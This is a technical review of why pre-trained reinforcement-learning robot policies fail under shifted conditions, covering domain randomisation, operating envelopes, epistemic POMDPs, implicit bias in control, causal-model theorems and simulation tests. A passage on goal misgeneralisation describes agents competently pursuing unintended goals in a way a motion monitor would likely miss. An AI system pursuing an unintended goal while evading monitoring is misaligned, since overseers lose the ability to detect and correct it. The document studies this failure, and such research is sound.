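# Why pre-trained reinforcement-learning robot policies fail under shifted conditions, and how to tell where they were meant to operate

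## Policies, conditions and operating envelopes

Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error. A program tries actions, receives a number (the reward) that scores the result, and adjusts itself so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. For a robot, the result is a *policy*, a function that turns the robot's observations into actions. Engineers often train the policy in a physics simulator, where experience is easy to collect and collisions break nothing, and then copy it onto a real machine. There the table may be more slippery than the simulated one, the object heavier, the camera image darker or the motors slower to respond, and a policy that nearly always succeeded in training may fail. The amount of change a policy can tolerate differs from policy to policy, and engineers can't determine it from the training score.

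### The loop, and what stays fixed

Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, trained a policy to make a seven-jointed arm slide a puck to a target on a table. At each time step, the policy receives the puck's target position and 52 numbers describing the arm and the puck (positions, angles, velocities), and it returns a target angle for each joint. The arm then moves, possibly moving the puck, and the policy receives a new observation. The reward is 0 when the puck is close enough to the target and −1 otherwise. A *rollout* is one complete run from a starting state to the end of the episode, here 100 steps or about four seconds. Training searches for the policy with the highest average total reward per rollout.

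This is *model-free* reinforcement learning, which means learning from reward without using a model of the environment to plan. Although the simulator is itself a model of the physics, it only supplied experience, about 100 million samples. Neither the training algorithm nor the finished policy searched through simulated futures to pick an action. Whatever the policy has learned about friction is spread across the parameters of a neural network, so there is usually no single friction value for an engineer to correct when the table changes.

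In this report, a *pre-trained* policy is one whose training is over and whose parameters stay fixed during testing and use. Elsewhere in machine learning, the word often describes a starting point for more training. A policy with fixed parameters can still adjust its behaviour. For example, the policy of Peng and colleagues has an internal memory that updates at every step, so it can push differently once the first contact has shown how the puck slides. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) likewise allows adaptation within an episode but not further training in the new environment.

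### One task, many environments

The same policy, starting from the same position, can produce different outcomes on different tables. *IV-Posterior* (López-Guevara, Burke and colleagues, 2020) uses ξ (the Greek letter xi) for the *environment parameters* that cause these differences, such as an object's mass, size and friction. The next state s′ has probability p(s′ | s, a; ξ), where s is the current state and a is the action. The environment parameters can also include delay, lighting and the amount of sensor noise.

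A reinforcement-learning task is usually described formally as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for what happens next, a reward and a distribution of starting states. Each value of ξ gives one such process, so "push the puck to the target" is a family of tasks. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor named such families in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (2015). In their example, a website's visitors differ in age, location and device, and the "context" is a hidden quantity that stays constant while the site deals with one visitor. In Kirk and colleagues' version, the context can alter everything about the task except the available actions, and it must stay fixed within an episode.

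That last condition is an idealisation, but often a reasonable one. Joint friction, an example in *Contextualize Me* (2022), determines how much torque a robot needs for a given movement, and it hardly changes from one second to the next. Latency can change faster. Peng and colleagues let the delay between actions vary at every step and held only the parameter of its distribution constant through an episode. In such cases ξ contains that parameter, and each individual delay is part of the randomness inside the rollout.

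The policy usually isn't given the value of ξ. Peng and colleagues gave the true values to a second network that scored actions during training, but not to the policy, because the values would be unavailable on the physical arm. Without memory, a policy has to push a slippery puck and a sticky one the same way if they look the same, even when they need different pushes.

### Four kinds of shift

*Shifted conditions* are environment parameters, observations or starting states that differ from those in training. There are four kinds, which make policies fail in different ways.

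Observation shifts change the sensor readings but not how the world behaves. In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for a simulated car with PPO, a widely used model-free algorithm, and ran it for 10,000 episodes at each of several noise settings. With clean sensors it never failed its task. Sensor noise at a setting of 0.05, scaled to the range of each reading, raised the task failure rate to 70 per cent, while noise of the same size on the car's actions left the rate at zero. They trained only one copy of the policy, so the exact figure may not hold for other copies, but the contrast is too large to be random error in the measurement.

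A shift in dynamics changes the effect of an action. On the physical arm, Peng and colleagues' main policy moved the puck to its target in 89 per cent of 28 trials. A version trained with only one value of puck friction succeeded in 48 per cent of 27 trials.

A starting-state shift puts the robot or the object where no training episode began. The simulated puck always started inside a fixed area of the table, so placing it outside that area is a starting-state shift. The physics is unchanged, but the policy must be able to handle unfamiliar states. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes this ability from generalising across environments, and a policy can be good at one and poor at the other.

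The fourth kind of shift changes which cue marks the goal. In a simulated robot-arm task from *Seeing is not Believing* (2023), a dirty patch has one diagonal pattern during training whenever the cube is on the arm's right, and the opposite diagonal whenever the cube is on its left. The pairing is reversed at test time, so a policy that had come to rely on the pattern would reach to the wrong side. This shift is easy to overlook when someone lists conditions one at a time, because every pattern and every cube position occurred in training and only the combination is new.

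Kirk and colleagues use nearly the same division, with changes of reward as the fourth kind. The cue problem differs from a change of reward because the designer's reward stays the same. Outside robotics it is called goal misgeneralisation, which Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, define as competent behaviour in pursuit of an unintended goal. The best-known case is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), where an agent meant to reach a piece of cheese in a maze had learned to go to the upper right corner. A robot arm with this fault would move as smoothly as before, so a monitor that watches for jerky or hesitant motion would probably miss it.

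### Inductive bias

Training data alone does not determine what a policy should do in conditions outside that data. That also depends on the learner's *inductive bias*, which the computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training examples (quoted in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, 2025). For example, a learner that can only fit straight lines has a strong bias, and no amount of data will make it fit a parabola. *Built-in* biases are those the designer chooses deliberately, such as requiring a network to treat left and right alike. *Acquired* biases come from the training algorithm and training data without anyone specifying them. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011) makes a related distinction between bias that experts supply by hand and bias that a system learns from a set of related tasks.

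Brown and Young trained agents in mazes to reach an object of one colour and shape, such as a red cross, and then had them choose between pairs of other objects. The reward did not favour "cross" over "red", yet shape tended to guide the agents' choices more strongly than colour. When the training had two stages with different target objects, preferences from the first stage survived the second, which is a clear example of an acquired bias. The preference for shape is harder to classify, because Brown and Young connect it with the type of image-processing network they used, which they chose without intending the preference.

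López-Guevara and colleagues use the term "inductive biases" more loosely, to mean the conditions in which a pre-trained policy does well. In their simulated task of moving a puck into a box, a pick-and-place policy worked best with pucks of low to medium mass. Bias is only one possible cause of this result, since the gripper may be unable to hold a heavy puck regardless of the policy's bias.

### Domain randomisation

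The commonest way to widen the conditions a policy can handle is *domain randomisation*: varying the simulator's parameters during training so that the policy meets a range of them. Before each episode the simulator draws ξ from a distribution ρ that the engineer has chosen. If R(π, ξ) stands for the total reward that policy π earns on average at ξ, training then maximises

J(π) = E[R(π, ξ)], with ξ drawn from ρ.

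Peng and colleagues varied 95 parameters in this way. Puck mass ranged from 0.1 to 0.4 kg, puck friction from 0.1 to 5, and the mass of each arm segment from a quarter to four times its normal value.

Because the formula averages over ξ, training can accept poor results at rare values of ξ in exchange for good results at common ones. Which values are common depends on ρ as well as on the end points of the range. Peng and colleagues sampled friction on a logarithmic scale, so half of all episodes had friction below about 0.7, although the range extends to 5. Widening the range strengthens the randomisation, which Kirk and colleagues note makes training harder.

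### Three sets of conditions

Engineers speak of a policy's *operating envelope*, a bounded set of conditions of use. The phrase covers three sets that need not coincide.

The *training range* is the set of conditions the policy was trained in. Listing one interval per parameter can overstate it. Kirk and colleagues give the example of a policy trained with friction between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, and with gravity between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. Training covers only two edges of the square defined by these intervals, so it never includes friction and gravity both at 0.5. Whether a policy can be expected to work in such untrained conditions is a theoretical question.

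The *declared conditions* are those for which the developer says the policy is intended. They stay the same even if tests show that the policy fails under some of them. A developer can also declare a distribution of conditions. In *DEPLOY-RL*, Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), who work on industrial processes such as papermaking, propose a "deployment contract" that names a distribution of operating conditions, a maximum failure probability, a statistical confidence setting and a fallback controller. In their tests, the distribution gave 70 per cent of its weight to normal operation and 30 per cent to stress.

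The *working region* is where the policy in fact succeeds at or above a stated rate p*:

W(p*) = { ξ : P(success | π, ξ) ≥ p* }.

The probability is taken over everything that still varies once ξ is fixed, such as the starting position and momentary sensor noise. Jang and colleagues define their "safe region" in the same way, but replace the probability of success with a score based on violations, tail risk and recovery time.

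The definition does not specify what counts as success, and the choice can decide the result. GS and colleagues tested a simulated walking robot that they had trained with TRPO, another model-free algorithm, and no safety term. Without added noise, it failed its task in 1.5 per cent of episodes. When they also counted every episode that exceeded a safety budget as a failure, the rate was 99.9 per cent. At p* = 0.95, these conditions are inside the working region if only task failures count, but far outside it if exceeding the safety budget also counts.

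GS and colleagues use p* for the highest acceptable *failure* rate, so their 0.05 corresponds to 0.95 here. They also call the region they measure an "operational design domain", but in standards that term means the conditions an automated system is designed for, which is closer to a declaration than to a measurement.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer has trained a pushing policy on friction coefficients between 0.2 and 0.6, and declares it fit for surfaces with coefficients between 0.4 and 1.0. Suppose also that we know its true success rate at six friction coefficients, with everything else held constant. All the numbers are invented.

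| Friction | Success rate | In training range | In declared conditions | In working region at p* = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.62 | no | no | no |
| 0.2 | 0.84 | yes | no | no |
| 0.4 | 0.97 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.6 | 0.98 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.8 | 0.93 | no | yes | yes |
| 1.0 | 0.72 | no | yes | no |

The last three columns all differ from one another. At 0.2, the policy falls short even though it was trained there, perhaps because a slippery puck overshoots and training optimized only average performance. At 0.8, it works despite never having been trained there. At 1.0, it does not perform as the developer promised.

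Averaging the success rates hides both shortfalls. The mean is 0.93 over the three trained values and exactly 0.90 over the four declared values, so a developer who reported either mean could claim to have met the threshold. But a user whose tables all have a friction of 1.0 would see 28 failures in every 100 attempts.

At p* = 0.60, the working region contains all six values. Raising p* to 0.70 removes 0.1, and raising it to 0.80 also removes 1.0. At 0.90 only 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 remain, at 0.95 only 0.4 and 0.6, at 0.98 only 0.6, and at 0.99 none. Raising p* can never enlarge the region, since any condition that meets a stricter threshold also meets a looser one. The training range and the declared conditions do not change with p*. The developer's declaration does not specify a success rate, so it is true for a user who accepts 0.70 but not for one who needs 0.90.

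The table doesn't show what happens at a friction of 0.7, or when the puck is also heavier. Adding parameters soon makes a complete table impossible. Six values for each of the 95 parameters that Peng and colleagues randomised would give about 10⁷⁴ combinations. For a real policy, someone has to decide which few parameters to vary and which combinations to try.

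## What theory says about conditions a policy never met

In Kirk and colleagues' example, a policy trains on only two edges of the square formed by friction and gravity. It never runs at the corner where both values are 0.5, so how it would behave there cannot affect its training score. Any prediction about that corner has to be based on something other than the score.

### Equal in training, different elsewhere

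The same reasoning applies to any policy, because the training objective J depends only on what a policy does in the situations that training produces. A policy with the highest possible J could act in any way at all in situations that never arose and still have exactly the same J. An objective with many equally good solutions is *underdetermined*, and more rollouts under the same conditions can't distinguish between them.

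Changing a neural network's output for one input usually changes its output for similar inputs, so a network that has mastered the training conditions may have little freedom in how it behaves under similar ones. Razin, Alexander and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control*, give an idea of how much freedom remains. They trained small networks to swing a simulated pendulum upright and hold it there, starting from two angles half a radian either side of upright. They trained one network normally and another of the same design with an added objective that rewarded letting the pendulum hang whenever it started from one of five other angles.

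From the two training angles, both networks brought the pendulum to within about 0.01 radians of upright. From the five other angles, the normal network still brought it to within about 0.04 radians, while the other network left it hanging almost straight down. An engineer who looked only at results from the training angles could not have told the two networks apart.

Ordinary training found the good solution here, and Razin and colleagues reported the median of five training runs, not the best. Some inductive bias must have favored that solution over others that did equally well in training. But inductive bias can also favor a solution that fails under new conditions, even when they closely resemble the old ones.

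### Hidden uncertainty in a fully observed task

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) studies new conditions that come from the same distribution as the training conditions, and assumes that each observation contains all the information the policy needs. Both assumptions should make generalisation easy.

In their main example, a robotic zookeeper has to find the otters to feed them, and it trains in a limited number of zoos. It can look through the enclosure windows, which works 95 per cent of the time in every zoo, or use a picture of a hand-drawn map that marks the otter enclosure unambiguously. A network can learn to read every training map correctly, so map-reading earns more reward in training and the robot learns to rely on the map. In a new zoo, though, the network may misread the map. If it reads only 85 per cent of new maps correctly (an invented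 figure), the robot will do 10 percentage points worse than one that looks through windows.

The map shows where the otters are, but the robot doesn't know the correct rule for reading it. Many rules fit all the training maps but give different answers on new ones, so a new map is compatible with several otter locations. A task whose observations leave the true state uncertain is a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. Ghosh and colleagues call theirs an *epistemic* POMDP because the uncertainty comes from limited knowledge, not from a poor sensor.

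The epistemic POMDP is built from a prior P(M), which assigns a probability to each Markov decision process M that might be the true task. Training supplies evidence D about what happens in the training conditions, and Bayes' rule uses it to turn the prior into a posterior P(M | D). Each episode starts with a random draw of M from this posterior, and the policy acts in that M until the episode ends. The policy observes the state at every step but never observes which M it is in.

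Ghosh and colleagues prove (their Proposition 5.1) that if the true task really does come from the prior, then

J_epistemic(π) = E[ J_M(π) | D ].

The left side is the average return of policy π in the epistemic POMDP, and the right side is π's expected return at test time, given everything that training revealed. They are equal because both average the same quantity over the same posterior. Known facts about POMDPs therefore apply to generalisation. The best policy in a POMDP generally needs memory, and the best policy without memory may have to choose some actions at random. An ordinary, fully observed decision process always has an optimal policy that needs neither memory nor randomness, and standard algorithms look for such a policy.

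The right side also has the same form as the objective for domain randomisation, with the posterior in place of the engineer's distribution ρ. Averaging over simulated tables is therefore right to the extent that ρ represents what the engineer doesn't know about the physical table. This correspondence also gives a reason for the internal memory in Peng and colleagues' policy. Ghosh and colleagues caution that although randomisation makes a task partially observable, the partial observability may not match the missing knowledge.

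#### Guessing the same label again

Ghosh and colleagues' second example is an experiment in which an agent sees a small picture of a piece of clothing and has to guess which of ten labels it carries. A correct guess ends the episode. After a wrong guess, the agent loses one point and must guess again for the same picture, up to 20 times. They trained a policy on 10,000 pictures with DQN, a model-free algorithm that learns the value of each action. The policy always gives the same label to the same picture, so if its first guess is wrong, it repeats that guess until the episode ends.

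The DQN policy did worse on new pictures than two variants with the same training performance. One variant guesses at random after a first mistake, and the other tries the labels from most to least likely without repeating any.

Suppose an agent has at most ten tries to label each new picture and guesses correctly the first time on 80 per cent of them. If it repeats its mistakes, it makes ten errors on each of the other 20 per cent, or 2.0 errors per picture on average. If it instead eliminates labels in random order, nine labels remain after the first mistake, and it tries four more wrong ones on average before reaching the right one. It then averages five errors on each picture it first gets wrong, or 1.0 across all pictures.

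| After a wrong first guess | Average errors, at most 10 tries | Average errors, at most 20 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same label | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Pick any of the ten labels at random | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Eliminate labels in random order | 1.0 | 1.0 |

All three strategies make zero errors on training pictures that the agent always labels correctly on the first try, so the training score is no reason to prefer elimination. The table also shows that a policy's response to its own mistakes matters more in longer episodes.

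Elimination requires the agent to remember which labels it has tried. An agent without memory, and with no limit on the number of tries, does best by picking each label with a probability proportional to the square root of that label's posterior probability. If one label has a posterior probability of 80 per cent and the other nine share the rest equally, the agent should pick the most likely label only 40 per cent of the time. It then makes 4.0 errors on average, four times as many as with elimination. Always picking the most likely label would be worse, because on one picture in five the episode would never end.

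#### How bad it can get

Ghosh and colleagues also constructed small decision problems in which sensible-looking policies do very badly. In one, an action earns 1 point per step in world A and loses c points per step in world B, while doing nothing earns 0 in both. Suppose world A has a probability of 99 per cent and c is 150. Always acting is optimal in 99 per cent of cases, but it loses 0.51 points per step on average. Tossing a coin to decide between acting and doing nothing loses half as much. For a robot, c might represent the damage from a collision that breaks the arm.

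In another problem, worlds A and B are equally likely. One action gives a reward of 1 in A and −2 in B, a second does the reverse, and a third gives 0 in both. A policy without memory should always choose the third action, although it is not the best action in either world. An engineer who found the best policy for each world separately and then combined them would never choose it, because neither policy uses the third action.

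Adding randomness everywhere doesn't solve the problem either. In a 20-level tree of left-or-right choices, the goal might lie at the end of either the all-left or the all-right path, with equal probability. The best policy without memory chooses at random at the top and then keeps going in the same direction, reaching the goal half the time. If it also takes a wrong turn one time in ten at each of the 19 later levels, its success rate falls to about 7 per cent. Randomness helps at the top, where the right direction is uncertain, but lowers the success rate at every later level.

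The weak point in this theory is that Proposition 5.1 depends on having the right prior, a probability distribution over every task a robot might face, and nobody has one. Ghosh and colleagues approximated it by training four policies on different random samples of the training levels while penalising disagreement between them. On four video games with 200 training levels each, this method beat PPO on new levels in three games and scored about the same in the fourth. In a maze game with only 50 training levels, PPO's score on new levels fell during training and ended below that of the random policy it started from. These are games, not robots, but the maze result shows that training can make a policy worse outside its training conditions.

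### Which solution gradient descent selects

The epistemic POMDP describes the policy a designer should want, but it doesn't explain why ordinary training found a good solution for the pendulum. To investigate this, Razin and colleagues studied an acquired bias in a much simpler problem, where they could work out exactly which of the tied solutions the training algorithm reaches.

The problem is the *linear quadratic regulator*, a standard model in control engineering. The state x is a list of D numbers, such as positions and velocities, and changes according to

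x_next = A x + B u, with u = K x.

The matrix A describes what the system does without control, B describes the effect of the control u, and K is the policy. In this version, the cost is the sum of the squared lengths of the state x over H steps, so the ideal controller sends the state to zero immediately. Training starts with K = 0 and repeatedly adjusts K in the direction that reduces the cost, a method called *policy gradient*. Razin and colleagues calculate that direction exactly from A and B, whereas a model-free algorithm must estimate it from rollouts.

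Earlier studies usually penalised large controls and trained from starting states that together covered every direction. Only one controller K then minimises the training cost, and it is optimal from every starting state. Razin and colleagues removed the penalty and left at least one direction uncovered, so infinitely many controllers minimise the training cost. These controllers all agree on the training states but can differ arbitrarily elsewhere. A and B stay the same in the test, so only the starting state shifts.

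To measure extrapolation, they start the system in an uncovered direction and calculate the squared length of the state after one step. They divide this by the same quantity for a baseline controller that is perfect in training but applies no control in the uncovered directions. A ratio of 1 means no extrapolation, and 0 means perfect extrapolation.

#### Two dimensions, one starting state

Suppose the state has two components and every training episode starts at (1, 0). The question is what the controller does at (0, 1).

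First let A and B be the identity matrix, so that the state stays where it is without control. An episode that starts on the first axis never leaves it. Each gradient update to K is a sum of terms that each contain a visited state. The second component of every visited state is zero, so the column of K that responds to that component stays at zero throughout training. The trained controller cancels the first component perfectly but does not respond to the second. A state that starts at (0, 1) therefore stays there for the whole episode, and the ratio is 1.

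Proposition 1 generalises this. At every stage of training, the controller applies zero control to any state that is perpendicular to all the states visited so far. It can therefore extrapolate only if training episodes explore directions that the starting states do not cover. Zero control isn't always harmful, because some systems settle down without help, but the policy then works because of the system's physics rather than anything it learned.

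Now let A be the "shift" matrix, which in two dimensions swaps the two components, and let the horizon H be 10. The untrained controller does nothing, so the state alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the first episode visits both axes.

The first update can be worked out by hand. A change in control at one step affects every later state, so earlier steps have larger weights. Steps that leave the first axis have weights 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, which total 30, and steps that leave the second axis have weights 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1, which total 25. Differentiating a square doubles these totals to 60 and 50. With the learning rate from Razin and colleagues' proof, here 1/60, the update removes all of the movement away from (1, 0) and five-sixths of the movement away from (0, 1).

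Training then stops, because the only training state already goes to zero. From (0, 1), the controller moves the state to (1/6, 0). The squared length is 1/36, compared with 1 for the baseline. Proposition 2 gives the general bound on the ratio:

4(D − 1)² / (H + D)².

With D = 2 and H = 10, the bound is 4/144, the same 1/36. Longer episodes reduce it further, to below 0.0004 at H = 100.

#### Why the minimum-norm rule fails

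Policy gradient does not always reach the controller with the smallest norm, meaning the smallest sum of squared parameters, among those that minimise the training cost. This differs from a well-known result in supervised learning, where a model learns from examples with correct answers. When many linear predictors fit the data perfectly, gradient descent starting from zero reaches the one with the smallest norm. Razin and colleagues prove that the baseline controller has the smallest norm of all the controllers that minimise the training cost, so policy gradient would always reach the baseline if the same rule applied. In the two-dimensional example, it instead reaches a controller whose squared parameters add up to about 1.69, compared with 1 for the baseline.

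The rule fails because the inputs change during training. Supervised learning uses the same examples throughout, but in control the policy influences which states come up. The finished controller sends (1, 0) straight to zero and never visits (0, 1). The untrained controller did visit (0, 1), because it was still bad at its task, and the update from that visit remains in K, so the finished controller handles that state fairly well.

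A list of starting positions can leave out much of what shaped the policy, so a developer describing the training range would also need a record of the states that training episodes passed through. Razin and colleagues suggest choosing starting states based on the exploration they lead to, but do not develop a method for this.

#### The pendulum and the quadcopter

Linear simulations with five state components and five steps agreed with the theory. The identity system produced no extrapolation, while shift systems and randomly generated ones produced a substantial amount. The pendulum result also loosely fits the theory, because an uncontrolled pendulum falls, so the first training episodes passed through the low angles later used as test positions. However, the pendulum equations don't limit the motor's torque, and a real motor might be too weak to lift the pendulum from the bottom.

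The second non-linear test used a simulated quadcopter, a small drone with four rotors, which had to reach a height of 1 metre and hover there. Training used seven starting positions, all at heights of 0.75 metres or more. Razin and colleagues then started the drone at 0.5 metres and recorded its state after 50 steps, or one second. The final heights are less uniform than the researchers' description of the extrapolation as near-perfect suggests. The table shows these heights for two controllers trained from the same seven positions.

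| Unseen start at 0.5 m, horizontal offset | Final height, first controller | Final height, second controller |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.00 m | 1.02 m |
| +0.25 m along x | 1.02 m | 0.64 m |
| +0.25 m along y | 1.04 m | 1.01 m |
| −0.25 m along x | 0.50 m | 0.91 m |
| −0.25 m along y | 0.88 m | 0.51 m |

The first controller came within 0.04 metres of the target height from three of the five positions, and the second from two. In its worst case, the first controller's drone was tilted by about 40 degrees and falling at 3.2 metres per second. From all seven training positions, both controllers finished at 1.00 metres. Underdetermination arose here without deliberate sabotage, since the two controllers looked equally good in training but failed from different positions.

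The claim of near-perfect extrapolation rests on comparing the policy's average cost with that of a non-extrapolating controller, a network that Razin and colleagues trained to fly to the ground from the unseen positions. A policy can do much better than that network and still crash sometimes. Extrapolation also weakened with distance. From five starts at 0.25 metres, the second controller never came within 0.04 metres of the target height.

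Another test doesn't fit the simple account of exploration. The drone was trained from a different set of positions, up to 0.5 metres to one side, then tested from positions up to 1.25 metres to one side. A falling drone doesn't drift sideways, so early training would not have visited these places. Yet one second after starting from each of the five unseen positions, the drone was within about 0.15 metres of the target along every axis, though in three cases it was still moving at more than 1 metre per second. Razin and colleagues conclude that non-linear systems need a better measure of exploration than the places a policy has visited.

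### When robustness requires a causal model

The discussion so far has assumed the same physics in training and testing. If friction or mass changes, a policy may need information beyond how the training system behaved. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) examines what a policy must contain to do well under a large set of such changes.

The right action under new conditions can depend on what causes what. Suppose that high joint friction and high joint temperature always occur together in the training data. Heat may make the parts swell and bind, or friction may produce the heat. If someone then fits a fan that cools the joint, friction falls only in the first case, so the robot should lower its torque in that case and keep it the same in the second. Both explanations fit the training data equally well, so a policy cannot learn from that data which torque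 to choose.

Richens and Everitt represent a task as a network of variables with arrows from causes to effects. The agent observes some of the variables, makes a decision and receives a utility. A *local intervention* changes one variable without reference to the others, for example by fixing its value or adding a constant to it. The agent is told which intervention took place, which makes its task easier than in most real deployments. Its *regret* is how far its expected utility falls below that of the best possible policy under the same intervention.

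The first theorem covers an agent that acts optimally under every local intervention and every random mixture of them. For almost all tasks, the agent's choices are enough to reconstruct the complete causal network of the variables that affect the utility, both the arrows and the probabilities. The second theorem allows a small regret δ. The reconstruction is then approximate, with an error that grows in proportion to δ, and it may miss weak causal links. The third theorem shows that, conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to work out a policy with low regret.

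The proof finds the point where the agent switches from one action to another. Suppose a robot must choose a firm or a gentle grip without first feeling the object. It earns 1 for a firm grip on a slippery object or a gentle grip on a dry one, and 0 otherwise. At first, 80 per cent of objects are slippery, but someone then wipes each object dry with probability q and tells the robot the value of q. A firm grip is best while 0.8(1 − q) exceeds 0.5, so an optimal robot switches to a gentle grip at q = 0.375. An observer who knows only the rewards and the switching point can calculate that 0.5/(1 − 0.375), or 80 per cent, of objects were slippery before wiping.

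If the robot is allowed a regret of up to 0.04, it can switch anywhere between q = 0.35 and q = 0.40, and the observer's estimate can range from 77 to 83 per cent. Doubling the permitted regret roughly doubles this uncertainty. To discover causes as well as probabilities, the observer intervenes on other variables and checks whether the switching point moves.

The theorems depend on strong assumptions. One is that the best policy varies with the conditions, since otherwise one fixed behaviour would work everywhere. Another is that the agent has low regret under all local interventions on all the relevant variables, which is far more than a warehouse robot needs. A policy that works for friction between 0.4 and 0.8 need not contain a full causal model. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer changes would reveal less causal knowledge, but they do not prove how much less.

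The most serious restriction for robotics is that the agent's decision must not affect the variables that determine its utility. Choosing a grip meets this condition because the grip doesn't change how wet the object is. Pushing a puck doesn't, because each push changes the position from which the next one starts. Richens and Everitt think their proofs would extend to such tasks.

#### From new conditions to new goals

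A later result does cover actions that change the state, but for new goals and not for new physics. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that receives a goal made up of as many as n subgoals in sequence. If its success probability is always at least (1 − δ) times the best possible, an observer can extract from its choices an estimate of every transition probability P in the environment. The error is at most

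√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For an event with a probability of one half and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.24 when the agent can handle 11 subgoals and about 0.07 when it can handle 101. The method is to give the agent either-or goals and see which option it pursues.

In 1991 Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour could arise from direct loops between sensing and acting, without any internal model of the world. Richens and colleagues conclude that a model-free algorithm can produce a general agent only by encoding a model in its policy, whether or not the policy uses that model to plan. Brooks's position still holds for simple behaviour, because Richens and colleagues prove that an agent pursuing only immediate outcomes needs no model. Their bound also gives no information about agents whose goals have a single step, such as Peng and colleagues' policy, which pushes a puck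 to one target at a time.

In tests of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, every agent failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumption. The average error of the extracted model still shrank at about the predicted rate as the agents learned to handle longer goals, which suggests that the worst-case assumption is stricter than necessary.

Richens and colleagues also point out that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. In the example of the joint that is both hot and stiff, an agent can predict perfectly how temperature and friction will develop under its own actions, and use those predictions to pursue any goal, without knowing which causes the other. It needs to know that only when the environment changes, as it does when someone installs the fan.

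### What the proofs leave open for neural policies on robots

Each of these theorems leaves out some features of real robots or their training. The linear controllers have no friction limits, collisions or cameras, and their training involves no random exploration. The result about goals assumes a finite number of fully visible states. A neural policy also starts training from random parameters rather than zero, so it still responds to directions it has never visited, and Proposition 1 doesn't predict how.

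Even where a proof applies, it may establish the direction of an effect without giving a useful estimate of its size. Razin and colleagues prove that a single update improves extrapolation on average in randomly generated linear systems. For five state components and five steps, their theorem guarantees an improvement of about 15 parts in a trillion at the largest learning rate it permits, so an engineer could not use it to set a safety margin. In their experiments on systems of that size, full training improved extrapolation substantially.

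The theorems also use measures other than success. Regret compares a policy with the best possible policy under the same conditions. If a puck is too heavy for the gripper, every policy fails, so a policy that drops it every time has zero regret, even though that mass lies outside the working region for any positive p*. The epistemic POMDP averages return over possible tasks, which can hide failures, as averaging did in the invented friction example.

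The negative results carry over to robots more easily than the positive ones. A single counterexample refutes the claim that a perfect training score guarantees success elsewhere, and the pendulum and the quadcopter are both counterexamples. A positive result holds only for systems that meet its assumptions, and nobody can currently check most of those assumptions for a large network controlling a physical arm. The two quadcopter controllers were trained with the same procedure from the same starting positions, and only flying them from new positions revealed where each one failed.

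## Simulation experiments that change one condition at a time

In a simulator, an engineer can run a trained policy under its training conditions, then change one factor and run it again. If nothing else differs and there are enough runs to average out chance variation, any loss of performance comes from the changed factor.

Comparing runs in matched pairs reduces the effect of chance. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides 8,000 such pairs for simulated robot arms. Both runs in a pair have the same starting state and the same actions until the hand nears an object. Then, in one run only, the target moves, the camera shifts or something else changes. The fourteen policies tested did not come from reinforcement learning alone, so they serve here only as a comparison. Their success rates fell by between 11.0 and 25.7 percentage points. The policy with the smallest fall had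 succeeded in only 26.1 per cent of the unchanged runs, and where it had succeeded, it failed in more than half of the matching changed runs. The size of a fall is therefore hard to interpret without the success rate in unchanged runs.

### Reliance on an irrelevant cue

An early experiment of this kind changed the colour of a key. In *Invariant Policy Optimization*, Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar (2020) trained an agent on a small grid to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Half of the 48 training layouts had red keys and half had green ones. The test layouts had grey keys, which work the same way. Agents trained with PPO earned an average reward of 0.94 with red or green keys and 0.80 with grey ones.

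The agent received a reward of 1 − 0.9t/250 if it reached the goal after t steps, and 0 if it never did. A reward of 0.94 corresponds to about 17 steps. An average of 0.80 could mean that the agent always reached the goal but took about 56 steps, or that it took about 17 steps in 85 per cent of layouts and never reached the goal in the rest.

The agent also may not have learned a false rule about colour, since both training colours opened the door. The simulator represents colours as integers, with red as 0, green as 1 and grey as 5, and Sonar and colleagues chose grey because it was furthest from the training values. The network therefore received a number five times as large as any it had seen in that position, which could disturb its output even if it had learned nothing about keys and colours. A camera doesn't encode grey this way, so the size of the loss is weak evidence about robots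 that use cameras.

Their experiment with a linear quadratic regulator gives better evidence of reliance on a cue. The controller received 20 numbers that fully described the state, plus 1,000 "distractor" numbers that were a scrambled copy of the same state. The scrambling differed between training domains and changed again in the test. A controller trained on two scramblings had an average cost of 97.7 on a new one. Training on ten reduced the cost to 68.8, compared with 32.1 for a controller given the state directly. The distractors were informative in training, and ordinary gradient descent produced controllers that relied on them even though the 20 state numbers were sufficient.

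Sonar and colleagues' remedy gives each training domain its own policy, and the agent acts on the average of these policies. Training updates one policy at a time, holding the others fixed, to increase the average policy's reward in that domain. It aims for a point where changing any one policy can't increase the reward in its domain, so that the same average is optimal in every training domain. This should prevent the agent from learning a rule that works for only one scrambling. With ten scramblings, the method lowered the cost to about 43.

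It earned 0.85 with grey keys, compared with 0.80 for PPO. That difference is only about 1.3 standard errors over ten training runs, so it may be due to chance. The gain in consistency is clearer, because the standard deviation between runs fell from 0.12 to 0.03.

### Pursuit of the wrong goal

Brown and Young ran a much larger set of tests on maze agents trained to reach coloured shapes. They trained 108 agents with either one goal object or two in succession, and another 190 with an additional object that earned no reward. They then tested every agent on all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, using 100 mazes for each pair, and recorded which object, if either, the agent reached first within 200 steps.

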